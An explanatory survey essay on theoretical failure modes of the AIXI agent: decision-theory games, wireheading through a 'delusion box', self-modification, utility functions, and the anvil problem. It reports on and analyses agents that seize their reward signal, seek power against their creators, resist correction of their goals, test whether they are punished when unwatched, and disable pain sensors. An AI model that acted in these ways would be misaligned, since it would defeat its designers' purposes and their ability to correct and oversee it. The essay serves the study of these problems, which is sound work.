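Several readers blamed the wiring. One compared it to a robot whose motors can't move it to the right, which no amount of intelligence would fix. Another proposed a repair in which a small surrounding program saves a copy of AIXItl in a distant register, lets AIXItl choose the contents of the other registers, runs the result, and then restores AIXItl from the copy. Each action AIXItl chooses is then a whole program for Rob. Omega inspects only the first eight registers and allows any code after the second wait, so this version could meet Omega's demands.

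Soares had anticipated the simplest version of this repair, which connects the output channel directly to the code. The resulting machine may stop being AIXItl after its first move, and then none of the theorems about AIXItl apply to it. A bad early experiment could leave it with a program that does nothing. The saved copy reduces this danger, but something else in the world might destroy the copy. Another commenter observed that Soares's program wins because its designer knew the rules. This makes the game weaker evidence that AIXItl reasons badly, though AIXItl wired in the obvious way would lose even if it knew the rules.

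Players that read each other's code can cooperate without demanding changes to it. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) study programs that look for proofs about each other. One of them cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. If "both cooperate" were provable, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By the theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and both cooperate. These programs cooperate in a single round, where AIXI does not, because they reason about what the other program computes.

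### A partner who measures heat

Soares's other game doesn't require anyone to read code. Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If Rob exploits a cooperating Omega, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets 0. If Omega defects, both get 1 whatever Rob does. Rob can discover how to exploit only through a long computation, which produces heat. Omega has a thermometer and defects if and only if Rob warms up.

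A sensible player avoids the long computation, cooperates and gets 2. AIXItl searches an enormous number of candidate programs every turn, even when the best action is simple. This keeps it hot, so Omega always defects and AIXItl gets 1. AIXItl may learn to predict this outcome perfectly, but none of its actions can turn the search off.

One commenter pointed out that a player who is always hot makes the thermometer useless. Suppose a hot Rob exploits with probability $x$ and cooperates otherwise. Omega gets $2(1-x)$ on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it does better to cooperate as long as Rob exploits less than half the time. An Omega that cared about its own payoff would then learn to ignore the heat. Soares replied that his Omega has committed itself to the simple rule. AIXItl does lose to that Omega, which gives up its own reward to punish thinking.

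Wyeth replies that situations like these two games almost never occur in practice, and he finds even the thermometer far-fetched. He also asks how a person would do if a doctor offered a life-saving treatment only to patients whose brain scan showed a certain pattern. For most patterns the patient would fail, since people can't set their own neurons. At best they could direct their attention and think certain kinds of thoughts. Wyeth suggests giving an approximation of AIXI the same ability by letting an inner agent choose which computations an outer agent performs and observe the results. He thinks the approximation would then do about as well as a person in these games.

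His second answer is the stronger one for comparing AIXItl with people. No one can rewrite their own brain on demand, so a person in Rob's position would not win Soares's first game. Humans bind themselves with contracts, deposits and witnesses, which are ordinary actions that AIXItl could also take. People have a modest advantage in the heat game because they can decide to stop thinking about something, at least roughly. In reply to a similar objection, Soares said that human weakness is no reason to stop caring about a problem, and that an ideal agent ought to win. That is a fair standard for an ideal agent, but relying on it means giving up the claim that people succeed where AIXItl fails.

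The claim that such cases are rare is harder to accept. Exact demands on eight registers are surely rare, but agents often deal with partners who react to how they think. LaVictoire and colleagues start from the observation that agents in the real world normally have some information about each other beyond the moves of the game. People judge each other by facial expressions and reputation, and anyone with a copy of a program can inspect or run it.

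### The hash-string game

*How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes the last game, in which the right move is obvious and nobody reads code or measures heat. The player sees a random-looking 512-bit string $h$ and presses one of two buttons, 0 or 1. After either press, it sees a 256-bit string $s$ that SHA-512, a standard scrambling function, turns into $h$. Pressing 1 also pays a dollar. Then the next round begins with a new string. A person ignores the strings and presses 1.

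AIXI should do well too. From past rounds it learns that each $h$ is the scrambled form of some shorter string. With unlimited computation, it can check all $2^{256}$ candidates, about $10^{77}$, and confirm that the current $h$ is one too. The current round is then like all the earlier ones, in which button 1 gave a reward. The post doesn't prove that AIXI behaves this way, but the reasoning is plausible.

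AIXItl cannot carry out that search. It sees the current $h$ before it sees $s$, and at most one 512-bit string in $2^{256}$ is the scrambled form of a 256-bit string. If the current $h$ were not one of them, the model that explained all the earlier rounds would be false. AIXItl has to allow for this case because it requires a proof, and the model's success in every earlier round does not prove that it holds in this one.

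Suppose, then, that the current string is random. A model has to account for why the pattern held in every past round and stopped now, which generally requires specifying the current round number. Some models that do this also predict that the reward is different this time and that pressing button 0 is rewarded. These are normally longer than the models in which button 1 still gives the reward, but on some reference machines they are shorter. If so, AIXItl may press 0. It gets nothing, sees $s$, and learns that the round was normal. In the next round the same doubt arises about a new string and a new round number, and the earlier rounds have no bearing on it, so the agent can repeat the mistake indefinitely.

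A commenter objected that the strings have nothing to do with the reward, so AIXItl should treat them as noise and press 1. It would if they were noise, but a model that treats them as noise needs 512 extra bits for every completed round, because it doesn't use the fact that $s$ determines $h$. After a few rounds, its weight is negligible compared with models that use this fact for past rounds and make an exception for the current one. The post's author similarly replied that AIXItl treats its failure to prove that $h$ is valid the same way it would treat a reliable signal that $h$ is invalid.

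The argument doesn't establish how often AIXItl would fail this way. Experience can't correct its preference in this game, but its initial preference depends on the reference machine, and on many machines it would press 1 from the start. People avoid the problem because they can consider a mathematical statement very probable without a proof, an ability studied in the theory of logical uncertainty, while AIXI avoids it by computing the answer. The failure therefore comes from the proof requirement that Hutter added to make AIXI computable, so it isn't evidence that updating on the Solomonoff prior goes wrong when computation is unlimited.

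## 2011 to 2025: agents that seize their reward signal or rewrite themselves

AIXItl loses the hash-string game because it can't compute enough. More computation makes the next problem worse, because it helps an agent find a way to get the highest possible reward without doing its task.

Suppose operators want AIXI to sort parcels, and after each turn they send it a reward between 0 and 1 for how well it sorted. In AIXI's formula, the reward is a number in the percept, and no term refers to parcels. If AIXI can reach the device that sends the number, some programs in its class describe what happens when it does, and AIXI scores that plan like any other. Suppose sorting brings an average reward of 0.8 per turn, while breaking into the device takes five turns without reward and then brings 1 on every turn. Over $N$ turns, sorting brings $0.8N$ and the break-in brings $N-5$, so the break-in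 is better whenever more than 25 turns remain. If there is also a 10% chance that the operators catch AIXI and cut off its reward for good, the break-in is better only when more than 45 turns remain.

The operators remain a threat afterwards, since they could take the device back. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward the creators chose. The worry is much older. LessWrong's *Delusion Box* credits Yudkowsky with an early argument that AIXI would take control of its reward channel, and Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, notes that Hutter discussed agents that corrupt the source of their rewards. Seizing the reward signal is usually called wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate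 their own brains through a wire.

An AIXI agent that has seized its reward signal gets more reward than one that does the intended task, and its beliefs may all be true. It fails only by a standard outside the formalism, which is the purpose its designers chose the reward to serve.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau gave a simple model of this behaviour in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They put a device called the delusion box between the agent and the world, which lets the agent choose its own observations. Each action has two parts. One goes to the inner environment, which is the world proper. The other is a program that the box uses to turn each observation from the inner environment into the one the agent receives. At first the program leaves observations unchanged. The agent isn't told that its actions work this way, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has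 explored enough to consider a box as probable as their arguments require.

They compare four agents that plan as AIXI does and differ only in what they count as utility and how they weight future turns.

| Agent | Utility in a turn | Turns that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | The next $m$, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations first meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All, each half as much as the one before |
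| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next $m$, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | Higher the less probable its prior made the whole history | Only the one $m$ turns ahead |

The reinforcement-learning agent, which is AIXI if its prior is Solomonoff's, programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let $P$ be its probability that a box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per turn. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, which allows for a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

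$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

For $\bar r=0.8$ this is about 83%. The bound is cautious because it assumes that an agent gets nothing if it tries to use a box that isn't there. If commands to use a missing box have no effect, any probability above zero is enough.

The goal-seeking agent judges success only by its observations, so it can succeed by faking them. Each turn of delay halves the value of success. If the real task takes ten turns and three faked observations would satisfy the goal, the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8%. If the agent can reach the goal as quickly in the world as in the box, speed is no reason to use the box.

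The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its observations easy to predict. Solomonoff's error bound grows with the complexity of the true environment, so the agent may make thousands of mistakes while learning to predict a complicated world. It makes fewer mistakes in learning only that its world has a box, because all the worlds with a box together have more prior weight than the true world alone. Once it believes there is a box, it programs the box to output a constant stream and predicts that stream perfectly.

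Only the knowledge-seeking agent mostly avoids the box. It gains utility from observations that rule out environments it still considers possible. Once it knows the box is there, observations it programs itself rule out nothing further, but the inner environment can still surprise it.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", giving proofs only where they could. The inequality for the reinforcement-learning agent comes close to a proof, given the assumption about $P$. The result for the knowledge-seeking agent is weaker because the argument covers only a version that already knows the true environment. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly.

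They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent is not subject to this temptation, but it also has no incentive to sort parcels. An agent that values improbable observations would keep watching a screen of random static, because each new pattern rules out more deterministic programs.

### The offer to become a simpleton

The box changes what the agent observes but not the agent itself. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) considers the same four types of agent when they can rewrite their own code, which the environment can read but not alter. Its main thought experiment is the Simpleton Gambit, which *Universal agents and utility functions* calls a "Faustian deal". The environment offers the agent maximal utility for turning itself into a program that takes the same default action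 forever.

LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* argues that an agent that maximises utility accepts the offer to become a simpleton, because no alternative yields more utility. The danger is accepting an offer that isn't genuine. Suppose a reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward of 0.7 per turn and believes with probability $p$ that the offer is genuine. It expects a simpleton to receive 1 per turn if the offer is genuine and nothing if it isn't. Accepting is then worth $p$ per turn, so the agent accepts when $p$ is above 0.7. If the offer turns out to be false, the agent can't correct its mistake, because it has replaced the program that could have noticed it.

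The other agents' choices follow from their utility functions by similar arithmetic, though this is an argument about a stylised offer, not a theorem about all environments. A prediction-seeking agent would accept a guarantee of correct predictions, and a goal-seeking agent would accept if the offer brought its goal sooner. The knowledge-seeking agent is the hardest to tempt, because a simpleton sees only what one fixed action reveals. The environment would have to give the agent more information than it could find by investigating for itself.

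*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* then combines the two set-ups, giving the agent a delusion box in an environment that can also overwrite its code. Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 in every turn in which its original code is intact, and argue that the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like it. The box can give the reinforcement-learning agent a reward of 1 every turn while its code is intact, so it only has to plan to keep its code that way. Their argument covers a special case in which the agent can turn only into a simpleton that sets the box to show no reward, and in which it still sees the true state of the world alongside the faked reward. They believe the conclusion holds more widely.

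The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must replace their observations to use the box, but they need real ones to notice danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first find a safe state by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but it needs more than survival, because an intact agent in a dull place learns nothing.

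### Three ways to value a changed future

These early models left open how an agent should score a future in which its own goals have changed. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines three agents that differ in two design choices. The first is whether the agent judges future events by the utility function it has now or by the one it will have then. The second is whether it predicts its future actions from its present policy or from the policy that a self-modification would install.

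A hedonistic agent judges each future turn by the utility function it will have at that time. An ignorant agent judges by its present utility function and assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, even if it rewrites its own code. A realistic agent also judges by its present utility function, but it predicts that if its goals change, it will act on the new ones.

Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. It can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose each turn is one game, with a utility of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and each game counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the weights add up to 10. Suppose also that the program normally wins 60% of its games. If it types the command, it still plays the current game properly, but from the next game on it has no reason to prefer good moves and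 wins 5%.

| Agent | Value of leaving the goal alone | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.05 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because it will then give every game the maximum score. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it expects to keep winning 60% of its games either way, so it might type the command by accident or to break a tie. The realistic agent calculates that if it types the command, the current game is worth 0.6 and all later games together are worth only $0.9\times 10\times 0.05=0.45$, so it doesn't type it. For all three agents, typing the command is worth 1.05, measured in games actually won.

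Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. Always switching to the constant utility function is optimal for the hedonistic agent. An optimal ignorant agent may make any self-modification, because modifying itself doesn't change the value it calculates. If the realistic agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic standard, every policy it later adopts chooses actions that are just as good by its original utility function.

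The proof of this last theorem considers one turn at a time. Suppose the agent considers a successor that would act worse than the present policy after some percept. Keeping the present policy does at least as well after every other percept and strictly better after that one. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so choosing the successor lowers its expected utility, and an optimal agent won't choose it. Hibbard had shown in 2012 that an optimal policy without self-modification exists, but the ignorant agent has such a policy too. The new theorem adds that a realistic agent has no harmful optimal policy.

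The guarantee holds only on-policy, so a successor may still be bad at handling situations it will never reach. It also requires that percepts not depend on the agent's internal changes and that the agent know what a modification would do to it. AIXI doesn't know this, and Everitt and colleagues observe that Cartesian agents such as AIXI are typically ignorant in their sense. AIXI might destroy itself without any motive to if its output channel could modify its code.

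Realistic agents also have their own problems. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, the agent resists correction for the same reason that it refuses the command. If the designers meant it to learn its goals gradually, it has a reason to freeze those goals early. It may also remove any built-in habit of exploring that lowers its expected utility.

The theorem doesn't rule out the delusion box. A realistic chess program whose utility is the reward it receives won't change its utility function, but it may tamper with the scoring program so that it receives 1 after every game, because doing so serves its existing goal very well.

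### From reward to utility functions

A designer who wants an agent to refuse the box has to define utility over something the box can't change. Bill Hibbard proposed computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. Suppose a robot's utility is the probability that the kitchen is clean. If the box passes observations through unchanged, seeing a clean kitchen might raise that probability from 10% to 95%. If the robot has programmed the box to show a clean kitchen, the same picture carries no information about the kitchen and the probability stays at 10%, so the robot gets more utility from cleaning than from faking the picture.

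*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* calls this the natural way to avoid wireheading but grants that it requires an accurate model. An agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while drying its hair. The reply is that an agent with such a bad model will fail in simpler ways than by wireheading. That is fair for gross errors, but it is less convincing when the model is wrong only about whether a particular action interferes with a sensor, because then the agent can deceive itself without knowing it.

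The designer also has to know how to state the goal. A robot's model of a kitchen may have no term for "clean", and human values are much harder to specify. Value learners, which *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games* credits to Dewey, start without knowing which preferences to satisfy and learn them from evidence. Their designers still face a specification problem, because they have to define what counts as evidence about those preferences.

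Extending AIXI's mathematics to such goals took longer. Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a function $u$ that assigns a number to every possible history of actions and percepts. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected $u$. Because the history includes the agent's own actions, $u$ can assign a different number when a picture of a clean kitchen follows a command to the box. Orseau and others had already suggested such general utility functions, but Wyeth and Hutter believe theirs is the first rigorous treatment.

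Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function $u$ to be continuous, which means roughly that the effect of events on its value shrinks to zero as they get further into the future. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent that first presses a button on turn $t$ gets utility $1-1/t$, and an agent that never presses it gets 0. Pressing on turn 10 gives 0.9 and pressing on turn 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more turn is always better, but waiting forever gives nothing, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy always exists when $u$ is continuous.

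Using a general utility function $u$ also requires deciding what a history is worth if it breaks off. This can happen because some programs in AIXI's class stop producing percepts after a while, which is why its prior is a semimeasure. With rewards, the decision is easy to miss, since one can simply count those received before the program stopped. With a general $u$, the value depends on what the break means. Most of the literature takes it literally, as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter consider it just as natural to interpret it as ignorance, meaning that the hypothesis makes no further predictions and the history goes on in some unknown way.

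On this second view, the missing probability could belong to any continuation, so a policy's value is its worst case over every way of distributing that probability, a calculation known as the Choquet integral. This reading can reverse a decision, as the paper's example environment shows. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance each turn of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward on turn $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$.

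Always choosing action 1 is worth 1 on either reading. Always choosing action 2 is worth

$$\sum_{t\ge 1}2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}=\tfrac{2}{3}$$

if the break is death, because the chance of still being there on turn $t$ is $2^{-t}$. If the break is ignorance, the agent assumes the worst about the missing turns, but in this environment the smallest possible reward is 1. The missing turns therefore add $\sum 2^{-t}(1-2^{-t})=\tfrac{2}{3}$, for a total of 4/3, and the risky policy wins. If 0 is also a possible reward and none are negative, the worst continuation pays nothing, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings agree.

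The ignorance reading has the technical advantage that, under suitable conditions on $u$, an algorithm can approximate the value from below, which isn't generally possible on the death reading when rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone is no reason to assume the worst, and they describe their analysis as exploratory. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

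### What people do

People can interfere with their own reward signals too. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever for electrical stimulation of certain brain areas, and addictive drugs work partly through related circuits. Ring and Orseau compare their reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and still receives information from the world. They think the human case is closer to their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, which have to blind themselves.

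Many people refuse such drugs, but this doesn't show that they care about anything besides pleasure. Drugs cost money, wear off and ruin health, so a pure pleasure-seeker with some foresight might also refuse them. Suber (2002) similarly notes in *Saving Machines From Themselves* that humans can already alter their deep structure with drugs and surgery, but not precisely enough to make deep changes without a high risk of death or disability.

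The philosopher Robert Nozick removed these costs by stipulation in 1974. He imagined an experience machine that gives a user any experiences they like while the user floats in a tank, believing that everything is real. He expected people to refuse the machine because they want more from life than experiences.

Someone might also refuse to enter the machine because they are reluctant to change their life at all. To separate this motive from a preference for reality, suppose a person learns that they have been in such a machine all along and can now leave. Someone who cared only about living in reality would leave no matter what life awaited them outside, while someone who cared only about pleasant experiences would leave only for a more pleasant life. Someone who would neither enter the machine nor leave it is probably attached to the life they already have.

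These choices are hypothetical, and people may not do what they say they would. Still, a reward maximiser like AIXI would always connect if it were certain of getting the maximum reward inside the machine. A parent who refuses because they want to bring up their actual children, not just experience doing so, isn't maximising a reward signal of that kind.

It is less clear why people would resist such a signal. Reducing Suffering's *How Likely Is Wireheading* suggests that evolution selected against organisms that fake their reward signals, and that agents that understand how to fake them may also see that doing so would defeat their present goals. It calls this argument speculative. The second part of the argument describes a realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' sense, such as someone who refuses a drug because they foresee what they would neglect once addicted. On this account, people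 escape the delusion box because they have goals beyond the signal, and AIXI could have those goals too and still reason the same way.

### Expected utility or its object

The four agents in Ring and Orseau's comparison support that diagnosis. All four choose actions by the same rule but only three use the box, so maximising expected utility can't be what makes an agent use it. The chess program illustrates a different problem. The ignorant agent has the right utility function but may still ruin itself, because it calculates expected utility from false predictions about its own future behaviour. Changing what it maximises wouldn't help, because it needs a model in which its actions can alter the agent itself, and a Cartesian agent doesn't have one.

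Blaming an agent's utility function for its failures is a sound defence of expected utility only if that function is fixed in advance. Everitt and colleagues note that, where self-modification is impossible, every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 whenever the latest action agrees with that policy. If a defender could choose the function after seeing the behaviour, no behaviour would count against expected utility. AIXI's utility function is fixed in advance as the sum of its rewards. The theory predicts that AIXI will take over the device that sends those rewards, and by that measure it is right to do so.

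Wyeth and Hutter's theorem guarantees a best policy for any continuous utility function, whether it values a clean kitchen or a picture of one. Designers who want a clean kitchen still have to avoid accidentally writing a function that values the picture, and neither Bayes' rule nor the Solomonoff prior helps them do that.

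## 2011 to 2025: the anvil argument

The anvil argument describes an agent that wrecks the computer it runs on without expecting any harm. The agent loses by its own standard, whereas one that seizes its reward signal at least gets what it maximises. *Anvil Problem*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry, credits the argument to Yudkowsky, who claimed that sooner or later either agent would let an anvil fall on itself simply to find out the result. AIXI can't run on any computer, so both sides of the debate imagine a very good approximation running on a chip in a robot with a camera, an arm and a receiver for rewards. The anvil stands for anything that would destroy the chip.

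The argument runs as follows.

1. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes actions as input and returns percepts.
2. The actions enter from outside the program, so no program describes the computation that chooses them, and none can describe an event that destroys it.
3. AIXI therefore plans as if it will choose the best action in every later turn, no matter what happens to the chip.
4. So nothing in its beliefs counts against dropping the anvil, and it will do so as soon as it sees some chance of a reward.

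The first three steps follow from AIXI's definition as a Cartesian agent, but the fourth doesn't. A program can't describe the destruction of AIXI's computation, but it can describe a world in which, once the anvil has fallen, every action has the same result and no reward ever comes. An AIXI that believed such a program would leave the anvil alone, even though it would be wrong about why the rewards stop.

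Suppose the robot's usual work brings a reward of 0.6 per turn and 100 turns remain, so carrying on is worth 60. AIXI gives a probability of $p$ to the idea that dropping the anvil will bring a reward of 1 on each of the 99 turns after the drop. The turn it spends on the experiment pays nothing. If it expects to go back to work when the idea turns out to be false, the experiment is worthwhile when

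$$99p+0.6\cdot 99\,(1-p)>60,$$

which means a $p$ above about 1.5%. If it expects no further reward when the idea is false, it needs $99p>60$, or a $p$ above about 61%. AIXI explores only when it expects to gain from exploring, so the dispute comes down to what it predicts for the turns after the anvil lands.

### Death as missing probability

Rob Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, defends the anvil argument in a dialogue with an imaginary opponent. He also showed a draft to three AIXI specialists and published their comments anonymously. One replied that AIXI doesn't need a special concept of death, because for an agent that cares only about reward, the end of all observations is effectively the same as an endless run of the same observation, such as a black image, with the same low reward. AIXI considers every computable continuation, including this one. It may not know before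 an anvil first hits it that this continuation is the right one, but neither would any other learner.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a precise version of this equivalence in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They interpret the amount by which a semimeasure's probabilities for the next percept fall short of 1 as the probability that no percept comes. AIXI chooses each action in response to a percept, so without one it never acts again.

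They then construct a second environment that is the same except for one extra percept. This percept occurs with probability equal to the gap, has reward 0, and repeats forever once it has appeared. Each policy has the same value in both environments, because a policy's value is a sum of rewards multiplied by probabilities and the extra percept adds only zeros. AIXI therefore treats death as a state with reward 0, although no designer specified that reward.

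This makes AIXI unusually sensitive to a constant shift in its rewards. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally changes no decision because every plan loses the same amount, but a plan that ends in death loses less because it has fewer turns. The table gives each plan's value for the robot above if AIXI is certain that the anvil would kill it at once.

| Reward scale | 100 turns of work | Dropping the anvil now |
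|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 60 | 0 |
| -1 to 0 | -40 | 0 |
| -1 to 0, with death explicitly set to -1 per turn | -40 | -100 |

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment and receives non-negative rewards will avoid certain immediate death as long as another action has some value, because death is then the worst possible outcome. If rewards are negative, death is the best possible outcome, and such an agent will take any action that makes it certain and immediate. They tentatively suggest that designers could use this as a safeguard, because an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was capable enough to find a way. They concede that this agent would also be dangerous and that giving it a safe means of self-destruction would be hard.

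On the negative scale, AIXI drops the anvil because it predicts the result correctly, which is the opposite of the mistake in the anvil argument. This behaviour also depends on reading the missing probability as death. Under the ignorance reading, which Wyeth and Hutter prefer to leave open, AIXI would assume the worst about the missing turns, value dropping the anvil at -100 and keep working.

Survival also changes what AIXI believes. Suppose two hypotheses differ only in the risk of death each turn, which is 10% under the first and zero under the second. Every turn that AIXI survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.9. Only AIXI's death could favour that hypothesis, and AIXI can't learn from its own death. If the two start out equally likely, the risky one has a probability of about 11% after 20 turns and 0.5% after 50, even if it is true. Martin and colleagues prove that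 AIXI's estimate of the risk along its actual path tends to zero in any computable environment, whatever the true risk.

This result, which they call counterintuitive, is less of a defect than it sounds. If a million AIXIs started in each kind of world, about 5,000 in the risky worlds would survive 50 turns, along with all of those in the safe worlds. About 0.5% of the survivors would then be in risky worlds, so a survivor would be right to give the risky hypothesis that probability. A person who survived 50 rounds of Russian roulette would also suspect that the gun was empty.

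The effect requires exposure to danger. An AIXI that never goes near a cliff gets no such evidence about it, so its survival doesn't make the fall seem safer. Its estimate of what an anvil would do depends on its prior and on what it learns indirectly.

### Whether evidence can correct the mistake

Bensinger thinks that AIXI would give death far too low a probability and that no amount of data would correct this. A newborn might drop an anvil on itself because it has never seen anything dangerous happen, but it would learn from more experience. He argues that AIXI makes the mistake because of its prior. Whatever AIXI has experienced, some program fits the record and goes on producing percepts. A program that fits the record and then stops needs an extra instruction to stop, which no past percept has required, so it is longer and gets less weight. Bensinger compares AIXI to someone who, after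 a run of bizarre accidents with a toaster, wonders how likely the universe is to end at the next attempt to make toast.

This is convincing for a program that lists the anvil as a special case, but not for one that simulates physics. Suppose AIXI's best hypothesis computes how matter in the room moves and copies each percept from the memory cells that store the camera's images. This program needs no special instruction about anvils. After the simulated anvil crushes the simulated chip, the program may search for the cells forever without writing another symbol, which counts as death, or it may copy the same dead value every turn. A program would need an extra rule for where percepts come from after the chip is gone to predict that the robot still sees the room.

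A commenter who is a Bayesian statistician gave a similar reason for expecting the immortal programs to be longer. Another reader objected that every program has to single out the chip anyway, since AIXI's percepts come from there. Bensinger answers that for every program that reduces AIXI to physics, there are simpler ones that agree with it about the past but make different predictions about the future. He gives no example, and nobody in the discussion calculated the programs' lengths, which depend on the choice of UTM.

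AIXI could also get more direct evidence if its hardware weren't all in one place. One reader imagined an AIXI running on machines in several cities that share their data. When an anvil falls on the machine in New York, the view from there goes black and the arms there stop moving, but AIXI's record continues, so it can learn from the accident as it learns from anything else. After a few such losses, AIXI would expect an anvil to do the same to the other machines and would have a reason to protect them.

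AIXI would learn less from watching a twin. It could see an anvil crush an identical robot, but its own percepts would continue. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing another AIXI lies outside AIXI's hypothesis class. AIXI therefore has no hypothesis in which the twin computes what it does. People have an advantage here. Bensinger can predict roughly how an unfamiliar hallucinogen would affect him from how it affects others, because he thinks of himself as one mind among many. AIXI can learn that crushed robots stop moving and that its camera sits on the same kind of robot, but it can't conclude anything from this about its own reasoning.

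In a reply to a commenter, Bensinger conceded that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI began without a conception of death and eventually formed one. The physics program and the scattered machines suggest that it could at least learn a usable substitute, that its percepts and rewards depend on certain hardware. It still could not predict how damage or an upgrade would change the way it chooses.

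### Punishment, pain and tampering

Bensinger's imaginary opponent proposes that an operator train AIXI out of the mistake by lowering its reward a little whenever it begins to lift the anvil and raising it whenever it moves away from a volcano. Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn what the operators consider dangerous and have no protection from a danger they hadn't thought of. They also couldn't punish a mountain-rescue robot simply for going near a cliff, since its job is to work there. If the robot suspected there was a lot of reward at the bottom, small penalties wouldn't stop it from jumping. The threatened loss might have to be about as large as all the reward it could still earn. The robot would also notice the operator's hand moving towards the button before each punishment, and it would have good reason to test whether it still loses reward near cliffs when nobody is watching.

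Wyeth would build the punishment into the robot's body. Sensors could lower the reward automatically when something hit or overheated the robot, as pain does, and AIXI would receive these signals long before it had learned what they meant. Designers wouldn't have to teach AIXI what its body is, and it would have no operator to evade. But the sensors don't help with a danger that gives no warning, and an AIXI that learned enough about how they work might disconnect them.

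He relies more on a change in how AIXI treats its past actions. Suppose engineers attach an electrode that makes the arm swing left when AIXI has chosen right. In the usual extension of AIXI to such cases, its history records "left". AIXI's programs never have to predict actions, so they don't have to explain this entry. Wyeth compares AIXI to a player who takes the controller from a friend who has been playing badly. The player learns nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's mistakes, and AIXI likewise learns nothing about its chip from the electrode.

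Wyeth's modified agent ignores the recorded actions. It works out from its percepts what it would have chosen in each past turn and gives those choices to its programs as input. When the agent chose right but the camera shows the arm going left, a program that fits the record has to describe how the electrode changes the effect of a choice. The shortest way to do this is probably to describe the physics of the chip. That physics also implies that a falling anvil would spoil every later action and perhaps end all reward. Engineers could therefore teach the agent to avoid anvils by tampering with it harmlessly.

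Wyeth proves a theorem that supports this. If the tampering follows a computable rule, the modified agent receives each sequence of percepts with the same probability as an untouched AIXI would in a world where the environment itself changes the actions by that rule. That world is in AIXI's class of environments, so the modified agent handles tampering as well as AIXI handles any other environment. The anonymous specialist had informally remarked that a world in which one action has the effect of another after turn 718 is just another environment.

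The theorem does not cover the step from electrodes to anvils, which depends on which programs are short. The proof also assumes that the agent recomputes its past choices correctly. A real approximation that gained computing power would disagree with some of its earlier, worse decisions and might mistake them for tampering. Wyeth has not been able to prove what would happen then. Other proposals, such as joint AIXI, have the agent predict its own actions instead.

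### The argument that AIXI would despair

Bensinger worries that AIXI will never see its chip as the source of its actions. Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, had already argued nearly the opposite in *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011). He expected an approximation of AIXI to learn how its chip works and conclude that its decisions make no difference.

Christiano puts the chip in an indestructible box, so anvils are no threat, and connects the box to the world by an input wire and an output wire. The universe obeys simple laws that the agent can discover, and specifying the signals on the two wires takes another 10,000 bits. Two models then predict every percept correctly. In the first, which may be called the control model, the agent's actions set the signal on the output wire and physics determines everything else. In the second, the physical model, physics determines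 everything, including what the chip computes, and the program doesn't use the agent's actions. Christiano estimates that the physical model saves about 10,000 bits because it doesn't have to specify where the actions enter the world. This makes it about $2^{10000}$ times as probable as the control model, and no percept will ever favour the control model.

If actions have no effect, all plans are worth the same, so the physical model doesn't affect the agent's decisions, however probable it is. Christiano argues that the agent still wouldn't act on the control model. In some programs, the agent's actions have no effect with one exception, such as a huge reward if it ever outputs a particular string of 19 binary digits. If that exception takes 100 bits to state, the program is still $2^{9900}$ times as probable as the control model. In this example, the agent would output the string, get no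 reward, and try another. Christiano doesn't claim that it would do exactly this, only that arbitrary programs of this kind would determine its behaviour.

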